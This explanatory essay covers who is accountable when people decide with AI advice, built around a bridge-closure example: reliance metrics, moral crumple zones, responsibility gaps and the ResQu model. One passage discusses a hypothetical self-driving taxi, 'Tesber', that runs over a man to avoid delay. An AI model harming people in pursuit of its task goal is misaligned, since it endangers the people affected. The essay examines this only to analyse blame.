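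The method covers only choices between two answers, so it doesn't suit decisions in which a person might settle on a figure between their own estimate and the AI's. It also requires the person's unaided answers, which organisations may not have recorded. When the case information is complicated, researchers can only estimate how well an ideal decision-maker would have done. For the three experiments, Guo and colleagues used an upper bound, which can make people's losses look larger than they were, although a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

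### Reliance measures and responsibility

Researchers have not settled on a way to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental studies, most published between 2023 and 2025, and found three approaches. Ten studies took the traditional approach, which counts accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. Another ten compared people's answers before and after the advice. The remaining two examined whether the technology's influence improved people's decisions or made them worse.

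The terms also conflict. Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one is "appropriate reliance" in the first approach, "correct AI reliance" in the second and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that unless researchers know a person's answer before the advice, they can't distinguish someone who followed the AI from someone who would have given the same answer anyway. In the 100 cases, the traditional approach would count the 10 that the person and the AI both got wrong as over-reliance, even though the advice didn't change the person's answer.

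The before-and-after approach uses two proportions. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their own answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong. In the 100 cases, someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance. The random follower scores 0.67 and 0.33. The person who looks out for the warning sign does much better, scoring 0.8 on both. These scores still make it look as if the person could have improved, but a perfect 1 on both would have required information they didn't have.

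It is also unclear how far the findings apply to professionals. According to Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used lay participants or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI system. Most of the 22 studies measured single encounters with a system, on tasks with a fixed right answer. A bridge official, however, may have used the same system for years, and closing a bridge for a storm can be a sound decision even if no damage would have occurred.

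A reliance level is a rate over many cases, so it can't be calculated for the official's decision on a single night. A reviewer of that decision can use only the reasoning behind the benchmark and ask which option had the lower expected loss, given the forecast and the inspector's report. This comparison is enough to show that an official who kept the bridge open decided badly.

A participant's score for following or rejecting advice can't show who is responsible for the decision, because in a typical experiment the researchers have already settled who decides by giving one participant the final choice. All three approaches in the review assume that the person stays in control and is responsible for the final decision, and none tests this. Raees and Papangelis suggest measuring how people take ownership of their decisions, but only as a topic for future research.

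A reliance score also leaves out why someone followed the advice. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) gives the example of a judge who has private information suggesting that a defendant is not a high risk. An algorithm recommends jail, and the judge complies for fear of the repercussions of overriding it. Another judge might weigh the same information carefully and still find the recommendation more convincing. Both would get the same reliance score, and someone would have to ask for their reasons to tell them apart.

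## Why the person who decides answers for the decision

A superior who orders a bridge kept open and an engineer who recommends keeping it open may use the same words. Thomas Hobbes began his chapter on counsel in *Leviathan* (1651) by noting that people confuse commands with advice because both use the imperative. He defined commanding as saying "do this" "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it", and counselling as saying it with reasons based on the benefit to the listener.

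The speaker's will settles the matter when they give a command, but the listener's will settles it when they receive counsel. Hobbes inferred that people can have a duty to obey a command, for instance because they promised to, but never a duty to follow counsel, since the harm of ignoring it is their own. If they promise to follow the counsel, it becomes a command. He also held that "he that demandeth counsel is author of it", so someone who asks for counsel cannot fairly accuse or punish the adviser for it, because asking gives the adviser permission to say what they think best.

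Hobbes made exceptions. The advice has to address the question under debate, and the state may punish a subject who advises another to break the law, even if the adviser did not know the law. He also called advisers corrupt if they respond to a request for counsel by stirring up the listener's passions instead of reasoning. He thought such advisers were serving themselves, and compared them, even when their advice was good, to a judge who takes a reward for a just sentence.

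His account doesn't fit the bridge case perfectly. The harm from ignoring advice about a bridge falls on drivers and taxpayers as well as the official. The official may therefore have a duty to follow good safety advice, while still being the one who decides. Protecting the adviser from punishment also doesn't show that the decision-maker must answer to anyone.

Thompson (2004), in *The Responsibility of Advisers*, argues against the common assumption that advisers bear no responsibility for what officials do on their advice. He criticises three grounds for absolving advisers: causation, intention and role. An engineer who gave careless advice about the bridge might plead that the official's choice came between her advice and the damage, that she never wanted the damage, or that her job was only to advise. Thompson holds that none of these grounds can be the only test of responsibility, though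 each may contribute to a full account. If he is right, the case for holding the official accountable can't depend on the adviser being innocent.

### The argument, tested on the bridge

The case for holding the official accountable has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Accountability for a decision attaches to whoever had the authority and the ability to settle it.
2. Advice leaves the matter unsettled, because the decision-maker can still accept, change or reject it.
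3. Better advice does not change who settled the matter.
4. Good advice therefore does not, by itself, move accountability from the decision-maker to the adviser.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about authority and ability. One reason to accept it is that the council wants to know why the bridge stayed open instead of closing, and the person who could have closed it is best placed to explain. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, offer two more reasons for wanting an identifiable person to be responsible for a decision made with AI. People who may face blame have an incentive to decide carefully, and people whom a decision wrongs should be able to demand an acknowledgement and an apology from someone. Baum and colleagues admit that both reasons need further defence. For example, a developer may also have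 an incentive to take care, and an explanation alone might satisfy some victims.

The versions below test the argument by changing only the quality of the advice. In each, the system reports a 2% chance of damage and recommends keeping the bridge open. The official, who has the power to close it, keeps it open, and the storm damages it.

| How the system reached 2% | What the official can say in justification | Blame the official deserves |
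|---|---|---|
| From current data, with a good record on similar nights | The expected costs favoured keeping it open, and there was good reason to trust the estimate | None, if nothing else pointed to danger |
| From last year's river levels, with no way for the official to notice | The same, although the estimate was wrong | None, if the official had no reason to check further |
| From last year's river levels, with the date of the data on the screen | Very little | Some, for missing or ignoring the date |

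The council would put its question to the same official in every case, but the cases differ in how good an answer the official has and how much blame remains after the council hears it.

If the council had passed a rule requiring the official to carry out whatever the system recommended, the recommendation would work as a command, just as counsel does for Hobbes once someone has promised to follow it. The advice would be as good as before, but the council would have to explain why it adopted the rule, and the official would answer only for carrying out the recommendation properly.

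Officials who accept every recommendation without thinking are a harder case for the argument. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes responsibility for a recommendation, which concerns its grounds, from responsibility for a decision, which concerns whether the person who adopted the recommendation exercised judgment or acted by reflex. But it adds that when someone adopts a recommendation without judgment, whoever is answerable for the recommendation is also answerable for the decision. This is plausible if it means that a supplier who knows officials click "accept" without reading has more to answer for, but much less so if it means the officials have less to answer for, since they could then escape accountability by not reading the advice.

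### What a recommendation leaves to the decision-maker

Even an excellent recommendation usually leaves the decision-maker with work to do, including weighing values. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, describes a recruiter, Susan, who wants a diverse workforce, likes a good work ethic and is wary of workaholics. She uses an AI system that ranks applicants, but she can't tell exactly how it weighs experience against education or whether it considers diversity. If she follows its ranking, her choice may reflect priorities she hasn't endorsed. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap, because the decision is less fully hers even though she made it.

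Zeiser also discusses a system that predicts which treatment other physicians would choose for a breast cancer patient. Its output can serve as a recommendation, but it doesn't show which goals or side effects those physicians thought most important. A system that only describes the situation leaves more for the user to decide. After an image classifier labels a mole "potentially cancerous", the doctor and patient still have to decide whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone. Even the label depends on value judgments the developers made when they chose and organised their data.

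Zeiser suggests giving users enough insight into a system's values to endorse them, or letting users adjust the system to fit their own. Coincidental agreement between Susan and the system isn't enough. But Susan can still be accountable when there is an attributability gap, because she chose to rely on the ranking and her company can ask her why.

The decision-maker is also responsible for facts that the system didn't have or didn't use properly. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal they can't see. An AI system with a reportedly high success rate classifies it from a photograph as a dog. But all the wolf photographs used to develop the system had snow in the background, and it identifies wolves by the snow. A wolf photographed on grass could pass for a dog. Someone who knew about the snow would ask where the photograph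 was taken.

Babushkina concludes that responsible decision-making with AI includes an obligation to evaluate the reasons for acting. Using AI does not normally excuse people from this, she argues, because, unlike a gun to the head or a hurricane, it leaves them free and able to seek out relevant information. They may therefore be to blame for letting their own understanding deteriorate, unless someone deceived or forced them.

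Finally, decision-makers have duties to the people affected. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that clinicians cannot transfer their accountability to a tool that is incapable of ethical judgment, and that their responsibilities involve relationships and practical wisdom as well as knowledge. The bridge official might have promised the hospital two hours' warning before any closure. If the system recommends closing the bridge immediately, it may be right about the consequences, but the official made the promise and has to decide whether the danger justifies breaking it.

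### When the adviser is far better

Hobbes thought that where infallible rules exist, as in geometry, no amount of experience can equal the counsel of someone who has learned the rule. An AI system might come close to being infallible. Suppose that, given the evidence, it recommends the better option on 999 nights out of 1,000, while the official alone would choose it on 950. The official doubts the system's recommendation on 20 nights, including the one night when it is wrong. Overriding the system on all 20 would correct one mistake and introduce 19. If the official can't tell which doubt is justified, deferring every time is the only sensible policy, and it may seem unfair to hold the official responsible for following it.

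But someone with only one sensible option still has other options. People routinely answer for obvious decisions, which is easy because the explanation is short. Here, the official can point to the system's record. Baum and colleagues accept that a track record can sometimes give a person grounds for siding with the system, but they point out that the person's record may be equally good, and that for tasks such as hiring it can be hard to establish who has done well. The official would also have to explain why the record applied to that night. If a barge had hit one of the piers that morning, a record from 1,000 ordinary nights might be a poor guide.

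The objection does show that the official's decision can become less important. If overriding the system is almost never sensible, the decisions that matter most are to install it, keep it running and have a person approve its recommendations. Whoever made those decisions has to answer for them. On an ordinary night, the official would have to answer for little more than checking that the system was working and that nothing unusual had happened.

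### When the adviser frames the choice

An adviser who controls which options the decision-maker sees may largely settle the decision in advance. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on how such restrictions affected participants' judgments of responsibility. Participants oversaw a safety-critical task with help from a simulated AI system that was always accurate. Some could choose among six actions. For others, the system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one.

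Whatever participants felt, the fewer options they have, the less true it is that advice leaves the decision open. A participant with six available actions makes the decision, but one who has a single action and no way to refuse it only confirms what the system has selected. If two actions are available, the participant can explain choosing one over the other, but the people who designed or authorised the restriction have to explain why the other four were unavailable.

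If the bridge system omits the $15,000 option of closing the bridge for only the three worst hours, an official who could easily have thought of it or asked about it should have to explain why they didn't. An official who had no means of discovering it has an excuse, and the council should question whoever left it out.

Framing can also be more subtle. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that an operator may remain responsible for the final decision while the system shapes the judgment by shifting the operator's attention and confidence. A large green "SAFE" above a small "2%" would leave every option available but make closing the bridge feel odd. Such influence can reduce the blame an official deserves without transferring the decision to the system. But if it is strong enough, it may leave the official with too little real control to answer for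 the decision in the ordinary way.

### Responsibility is not a fixed sum

In several of these cases, more than one person is responsible, and holding the supplier responsible does not necessarily make the official less so. A repair bill is different because its total is fixed. If two parties split a $1,000,000 bill and one pays $400,000, the other owes only $600,000.

Suppose the supplier knew that the system used last year's river levels and said nothing, while the official saw the date on the screen and ignored it. The council can demand a full explanation from both. The supplier's dishonesty did not make the official any less careless. If the supplier had also hidden the date, the official would deserve less blame, but only because the official would then have had an excuse.

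*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* assigns responsibility both to those who delegate tasks to AI systems and to those who design those systems. When many people contribute to a harm, it may be hard to find out who is responsible, and perhaps nobody is. This is known as the problem of many hands. For example, each contribution might have been harmless alone, or nobody could have foreseen the combination. Companies can also use the complexity to avoid blame. Baum and colleagues argue that giving a person the final decision helps because it provides at least one obvious candidate for direct responsibility. They add that companies that could and should have done more may also be responsible.

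Hobbes favoured a similar arrangement for a different reason. He wanted good decisions, and he thought that several advisers notice more than one does, but only when a single person hears them separately and makes the final decision. The arrangement also makes it clear whom to question afterwards.

### Moral luck

Suppose two officials at different bridges ignore the same warning about old river data. One bridge survives and the other is damaged, only because the wind blew in a different direction. It seems unfair to blame one official more for something neither controlled. Yet most people blame a reckless driver who kills a child more than an equally reckless driver who hits nobody. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous as "moral luck" in a pair of papers in 1976.

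Some philosophers deny that luck can make a person more blameworthy. They can attribute the difference in people's reactions to outcome bias, or to only one driver having caused a loss that someone must compensate. One of these philosophers, Michael Zimmerman, holds that the unlucky person is to blame for more things, but not to a greater degree. On his view, the official whose bridge was damaged is to blame for both the careless order and the damage, but is no more to blame than the other official.

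Others accept that results affect blame. The difficulty of eliminating luck completely gives their view some support. Nagel pointed out that luck also affects which situations people face and what kind of people they become. An official who would have ignored the warning but was on holiday that week seems less blameworthy than the two who did ignore it, even though the holiday was also luck.

Neither view changes who answers for each order. Luck may determine whether there is any damage to be liable for and whether a council investigates, but both officials had the authority to close their bridges.

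Luck can also affect the quality of the advice. Two officials might accept every recommendation unread, one from an excellent system and the other from a poor one. If neither has any reason to think their system is good, they are equally careless, and the first deserves no credit for the excellent advice. Good advice justifies a decision-maker only if they had some reason to rely on it.

Williams also described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We would expect the driver to feel what Williams called "agent-regret", which a bystander would not feel. An official who followed sound advice and lost the bridge might feel it too, and might reasonably apologise to the town without having done anything wrong.

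### Responsibility gaps

If neither the decision-maker nor anyone else could have foreseen an AI system's error, there may be nobody to blame for it. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn would make such cases common. Traditionally, the operator is responsible if a machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it is faulty. Both rules depend on control. The operator can decide how to use the machine because the operating manual describes what it will do. A machine that changes its own rules during use may do things that neither the operator nor the manufacturer could have predicted.

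One of Matthias's examples is a vehicle on Mars that learns from experience which terrain is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't steer it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and the vehicle acted on what it had learned on Mars. In another, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting is expensive. Matthias argued that a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make some errors, so these errors are not simply product defects. He thought giving up such machines was unrealistic, so he concluded that society faces a gap that traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot close.

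*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides the replies into three groups. "Fatalists" agree that the gap cannot be closed, "deflationists" think existing institutions can cope with it, and a middle group proposes new forms of responsibility, such as a forward-looking responsibility to put things right. Those who deny that gaps exist often trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver who may have had no control when the car crashed still chose to drink, just as someone chose to use the learning machine. Baum and colleagues reply that tracing often fails, because the people who made the earlier choice may have tested the system properly, been unable to foresee the particular error, and even chosen the best system anyone could have built.

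Some philosophers see an advantage in responsibility gaps, where nobody is responsible for an error, because being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, imagine a government choosing between human officials and an AI system to decide applications for financial aid, where both would make the same number and kinds of errors. The usual view is that the government should choose the officials, so that someone is responsible for each error. A responsible person may suffer punishment, blame and guilt, and Munch and colleagues think that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for someone even without these effects. They ask the reader to imagine having a daughter who was badly hurt in a fight that either she or the other person wrongly started. Even if nobody will ever find out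 who started it, a parent would hope, for the daughter's sake, that it wasn't her.

This gives the government one reason to prefer the AI system, though other reasons may outweigh it. For example, rejected applicants have an interest in being able to hold someone responsible, and under the AI system there would be nobody. The argument also applies only where human officials would be culpable for their errors, since people who make reasonable mistakes are not wrongdoers.

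The bridge differs from most of these examples because a person makes the decision. Matthias considered having a human expert check and take responsibility for every diagnosis made by a system that looks for lung cancer, but rejected this because the system was meant for places that had no expert. Even with a competent person deciding about the bridge, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the damage if an unforeseeable fault produced the 2% estimate. The official is still accountable, though, because they can explain the decision to keep the bridge open and the council can judge the explanation.

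### Whether a person needs the system's reasons

A decision-maker may be unable to explain much if an AI system gives only a recommendation. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with Herbert, a human resources manager, and April, a black applicant whom an AI system recommends rejecting. The system is biased against black women, but a trustworthy body has accredited it, and Herbert justifiably believes that it is fair. If he follows the recommendation, he knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not morally responsible for the discrimination. An explanation could change this if it showed that the system relied heavily on April's university, hobbies and postcode, because Herbert might notice that these were clues to her race.

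In a second version, Herbert has read the applications himself and put April in his top three, but the system has not. April has excellent grades, relevant experience and a useful foreign language. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with exactly these qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues think that either keeping or dropping April would be arbitrary. They argue that a recommendation is pointless when it matches the person's own judgment. When it differs and the person's reasons are not conclusive, they think an unexplained recommendation undermines the knowledge the person needs in order to be responsible.

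The dilemma is overstated. An independent recommendation that matches Herbert's view can give him good reason to be more confident. He also doesn't always need the system's reasons to resolve a disagreement sensibly, because he might know its track record and what information it used. In the experiments on predicting demand, knowing what information the algorithm used reduced people's errors even though they couldn't see how it worked.

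There is still a good case for giving reasons when someone has to justify a decision to the person affected. If Herbert says only that the system is usually right, he may explain why he relied on it, but April won't know what counted against her or have anything to dispute. Baum and colleagues accept exceptions, such as film recommendations, where little is at stake, and some uses of self-driving cars, where there is no time to explain anything to a human driver.

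Their conclusion is also narrower than it may sound, because they use "responsibility" to mean deserving praise or blame. If Herbert lacked the system's reasons, he might not be blameworthy for discrimination, but his company could still require him to explain why he rejected April. It could also ask whoever bought the system why Herbert had to use it without explanations. Zeiser notes that someone who can't justify a decision because they relied on an opaque system may still deserve blame for negligence.

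### Whether an AI system can itself be accountable

Another way to fill a responsibility gap is to hold the AI system responsible. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that this is possible in one sense. They compare Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit and runs over a man lying in the road to avoid a delay, with Tesber, a self-driving taxi that does the same for the same purpose. Travis's action shows that he is ruthless. On several standard theories of desire, including one that equates desires with learning from reward, Tesber can also have desires. It lacks any desire to avoid killing people, which explains what it did. Altehenger and colleagues conclude that it is fitting to judge Tesber ruthless and disapprove of it.

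They consider Hakli and Mäkelä's objection that robots resemble manipulated people because engineers gave the robots their goals. They answer that if a bad childhood or an evil neuroscientist had made Travis ruthless, punishing him might be unfair, but he would still be ruthless. They do not claim that AI systems deserve punishment or are obliged to justify their actions, so their argument doesn't show that a system can be accountable in the sense that matters to a council.

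Critics doubt that AI systems are moral agents. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that anyone with access to a digital system can upgrade it or instruct it to change its characteristics, so nobody can assume it has the lasting traits of a moral agent. Altehenger and colleagues use the same flexibility to support their case. They argue that because designers could easily have given Tesber a desire not to kill, the absence of that desire explains its behaviour in a way that it wouldn't for a dog. The two sides disagree about whether a trait that someone else can change at will still belongs to the system. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It defines free will as the capacity to act intentionally, choose between alternatives and control the resulting actions. Moral responsibility also requires moral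 cognition, but AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for it.

In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies conditions for institutional accountability much like Bovens's to AI. He thinks today's systems too often fail these conditions, because people cannot question the systems, discuss their actions with them or sanction them. The council could obtain the bridge system's records and, if the system could converse, ask it questions. Sanctioning it would be harder, because its owner would bear the loss if the council fined it or switched it off.

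An AI agent with its own money might be different. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that no technical obstacle prevents an agent from trading stocks from bank accounts it controls. If such an agent caused harm and had no identifiable owner, there might be nobody else to pursue, so ways of holding the agent itself accountable would be useful. This practical argument for new institutions doesn't require that the agent be able to feel guilt or deserve blame.

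An official has the power to decide about the bridge, so the argument for making the system accountable is weaker. Even if the council could question and sanction the system, it would be holding the system accountable for its recommendation, not for the official's decision. A human engineer who advises the official already meets all of Kun's conditions, and she can answer for her advice while the official answers for the order.

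## Checking whether the person had real control

Someone can be formally in charge of a decision and still have almost no chance to decide differently. The case for holding the bridge official accountable relied on authority and ability, and so far the official has usually had both. The official had one decision to make, the forecast on the screen, and time to think.

In a third version of the case, the official works in a regional control room and approves or rejects 200 recommendations a shift, for every bridge, floodgate and low-lying road in the area. Each recommendation appears for 20 seconds as the words "keep it open" or "close it", without the 2% estimate or any of the data. The official approves keeping the bridge open, and the storm damages it.

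### Six checks

Real control means having the authority, information, time and alternatives needed to decide differently. A reviewer can test for this with six checks, which should be about the conditions on the night of the decision, not the job description.

| Check | Question for the reviewer | Control-room official |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | Could the official reject the recommendation without asking anyone? | Yes, on paper |
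| Access to the inputs | Could the official see the estimate and the data behind it? | No |
| Time | Was there time to examine the recommendation? | 20 seconds |
| Competence | Could the official have recognised a bad recommendation? | Not without the data, however good the training |
| A real alternative | Would rejecting it have led to a closed bridge? | Only if a crew was ready to close it |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Could the official reject it without suffering for it? | Not if managers count rejections as errors |

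Twenty seconds is enough to read a recommendation but not to examine it. The 200 approvals take about 67 minutes in total, so unless other duties fill the shift, whoever chose the 20 seconds could have allowed more. Letting the official divide up the 67 minutes freely wouldn't help much. If a proper check takes ten minutes, six checks would leave about two seconds for each of the other 194 recommendations, and without the data the official can't tell which six to check.

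Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe what engineers call a responsibility–authority double bind, in which someone has a duty but lacks the authority to carry it out. The control-room official has authority but lacks the means to use it. Douer and Meyer point out that this too can separate a person's duties from their influence on what happens, for example when the operator cannot see how the system works.

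The last two checks are easy to overlook. If rejecting a recommendation only sends it back to the queue, the official can refuse but can't close the bridge. And if managers require a written report for every rejection but none for approvals, approving is the safe choice for the official regardless of the storm. The judge who jailed a defendant for fear of repercussions from overriding an algorithm was in a similar position. Requiring reasons for a rejection doesn't penalize it if approvals need reasons too.

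The weight of each check depends on the case. If the official had no real alternative, the other five checks hardly matter. A shortage of time matters less when the problem is obvious, as a photograph of a collapsed pier takes only five seconds to understand. The reviewer therefore has to ask whether the official could have discovered a reason to close the bridge that night and acted on it.

None of the six is about the quality of the advice. The control-room official couldn't see the 2% and had 20 seconds, whether the figure came from current data or from last year's river levels. A person can lack control even when the advice is good, so a lack of control doesn't show that the advice was bad.

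The official still has to answer for what they could control, such as whether they told anyone that 20 seconds was too short. An official who had switched off the data display to finish sooner would also have to answer for not seeing the data. Otherwise, the council should put most of its questions to whoever set the pace and designed the screen, because their choices ensured that nobody would examine the recommendation.

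### Moral crumple zones

When assigning responsibility, people often start with whoever was nearest the controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in a moral crumple zone the operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

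One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

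The operators did make the accident worse, and Elish doesn't deny it. A presidential commission concluded that, without human failures, it would have been a minor incident. She objects that an account of the operators' mistakes leaves out the people who designed the control room, the managers who had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that started the accident, and the regulators who had neglected valve maintenance. On the six checks, the operators failed mainly on access to the inputs, and Elish adds that they lacked the authority to correct the problems.

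The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is a harder case because the pilots had more control. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot could no longer work and the pilots had to take over. One of them pulled the nose up, which put the aircraft into a stall, and 228 people died. The remedy was to lower the nose, and Elish thinks the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to do so. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that largely flew themselves, and skills fade when people don't use them. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At one point the nose was so high that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped, and then lowering the nose, the correct response, set it off again.

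A reviewer who checks competence should therefore ask when the person last did the task unaided, because a certificate can't show whether the skill has lasted. The autopilot was also certified, and according to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly under the certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed under that standard.

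Early reports can be especially misleading. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief did not rule out charges against the safety driver, whom a video showed looking down, but said Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's software controlled the car.

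Elish contrasts these accidents with those involving the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated no dose. The technicians largely escaped blame. By the time the public learned of the accidents, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. She thinks moral crumple zones are most likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident. Her argument concerns public perceptions of blame, particularly in the United States, rather than legal liability, and she doesn't claim that every automated system produces moral crumple zones.

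The control-room official fits her description well. An official who had the forecast, the inspector's report and an hour to think does not, even if newspapers criticize both officials just as harshly, because the second official could have closed the bridge for a good reason but didn't.

### Whether one person's choice was decisive

More than one person may have had to agree to keep the bridge open. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* proposes a way to measure how much an outcome depended on each person's choice. Checking only whether the outcome would have changed if that person had chosen differently can miss their contribution. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result, although the votes plainly caused the victory.

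Their solution is to find the smallest number of changes to the rest of the situation that would make a person's choice decisive. If that number is k, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). Someone whose choice was not a cause has a degree of 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before any one winning voter's choice became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

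An official who alone decides to keep the bridge open also has a degree of 1. If a panel of three votes 3–0 to keep it open, one member would have to switch before another's vote became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/2. If the vote is 2–1, the two in the majority each have a degree of 1 and the dissenter has 0. The degrees add up to 1.5 in the first vote and 2 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total. Each member of the unanimous panel still owes the council a full explanation.

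The control-room official also has a degree of 1, as long as a rejection would have closed the bridge. The system's recommendation has a degree of 1 too, if the official would have approved the opposite recommendation just as quickly. The measure therefore can't distinguish an official who studied the forecast for an hour from one who clicked after 20 seconds. It shows that the click affected the outcome, but not whether the official understood the choice.

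The answer also depends on how the situation is described. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If the description includes only the throws and the broken bottle, both throws are causes, each with a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit, only Suzy's throw is a cause, and its degree is 1. That degree falls back to 1/2 if we rule out the possibility that Billy, who is accurate, would miss. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, regards this dependence on the description as an advantage, because it makes people argue about which description best represents the facts. A council would face the same argument if a deputy had been ready to reopen the bridge whenever the official closed it.

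Chockler and Halpern define "degree of blame" as the degree of responsibility a person could expect to have, given what they knew before acting. If all ten marksmen in a firing squad shoot, but only one has live bullets, that one has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0. If none of them knew who had the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

For an official who had only the 2% forecast, the degree of blame for the damage is 0.02, because there was a 2% chance that keeping the bridge open would let the damage happen, and in that case the degree of responsibility would be 1. For an official who had read about the cracks, the degree of blame is 0.10. If the report was on the official's desk unread, the reviewer has to choose between judging by what the official knew and judging by what they should have known. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar choice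 for a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it endangers people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what they knew, but high given what they would have learned from the medical literature and a blood pressure test. One could also use what the doctor believes after the patient's death, but that would mean judging the decision with hindsight.

A degree of blame doesn't measure how blameworthy someone is. The degree of blame would be 0.02 whether closing the bridge cost $50,000 or $50, but keeping it open to save $50 would be reckless. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the person's intentions and alternatives, and accept that moral questions require both.

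### The person's share over many decisions

Douer and Meyer measure something different with their Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu. Given a long run of decisions, they ask how much of what the person did could not have been predicted from the system's output. For a choice between two actions, the formula is

ResQu = H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is the person's action and Y is the system's output. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(X) is the uncertainty about the person's action before one sees the system's output, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. An action that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain one has an entropy of 0.

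Suppose half the system's recommendations are to close and half are to keep open, and the official follows 90% of each kind. To an observer who hasn't seen the recommendation, the official is equally likely to do either, so H(X) is 1 bit. After seeing it, the observer can predict the official's action with 90% confidence. The remaining uncertainty is 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.47 bits. Dividing this by H(X) gives a score of 0.47.

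| What the official does | Agreement with the system | ResQu |
|---|---|---|
| Follows most recommendations | 90% | 0.47 |
| Follows nearly all | 99% | 0.08 |
| Follows all | 100% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 0 |

Unlike the reliance level, the score doesn't require the person's unaided answers. The full version of the formula uses the action finally carried out instead of the person's choice, so it also covers systems that can overrule their operators. If the bridge system could lower or raise the barriers regardless of what the official chose, the official's share would be 0.

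Douer and Meyer then calculated the share for an ideally rational person who has some independent information and knows how good the system is. They proved that the person's share falls as the system becomes more sensitive, meaning better at telling two kinds of case apart, such as dangerous and safe nights. In their numerical example, the share drops below 20% when the system is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and almost to 0 when it is three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40–60% if both are very sensitive and 60–80% if neither is, since poor advice adds little to what the person can already see.

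A person's share of responsibility increases when their goals differ from the system's. If the system is three times as sensitive as the person, the person's share is normally under 10%, but it rises to 40–50% when one of them needs evidence more than ten times as strong as the other does before acting. For example, an official told to protect the only road to a hospital would rely less on a system built to minimise costs, however accurate its forecasts.

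The model does not include time, so it makes no difference whether the system waits for approval or goes ahead unless someone stops it. This may matter a great deal in a control room. If an unanswered recommendation counts as approved after 20 seconds, a distracted official keeps the bridge open by doing nothing.

### Why a small share does not mean less accountability

These results are a problem for the view that accountability should follow causal contribution. Suppose the city buys a better system and the official sensibly goes from following 90% of its recommendations to following 99%. The official's ResQu score falls from 0.47 to 0.08. If accountability fell with it, the city could make its officials less answerable just by improving their advice, even though they would have the same powers and the council would have the same reasons to question them.

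Douer and Meyer see the mismatch mainly as a danger to operators, warning that those who contributed very little may face unjustified legal liability and blame themselves for the outcome. That is a good reason not to blame the control-room official for data nobody could see. But an official who examines every recommendation and nearly always finds it sound has real control, and can still score 0.08. An official who can't examine any of them and rejects one in a hundred on a hunch can get the same score without having real control.

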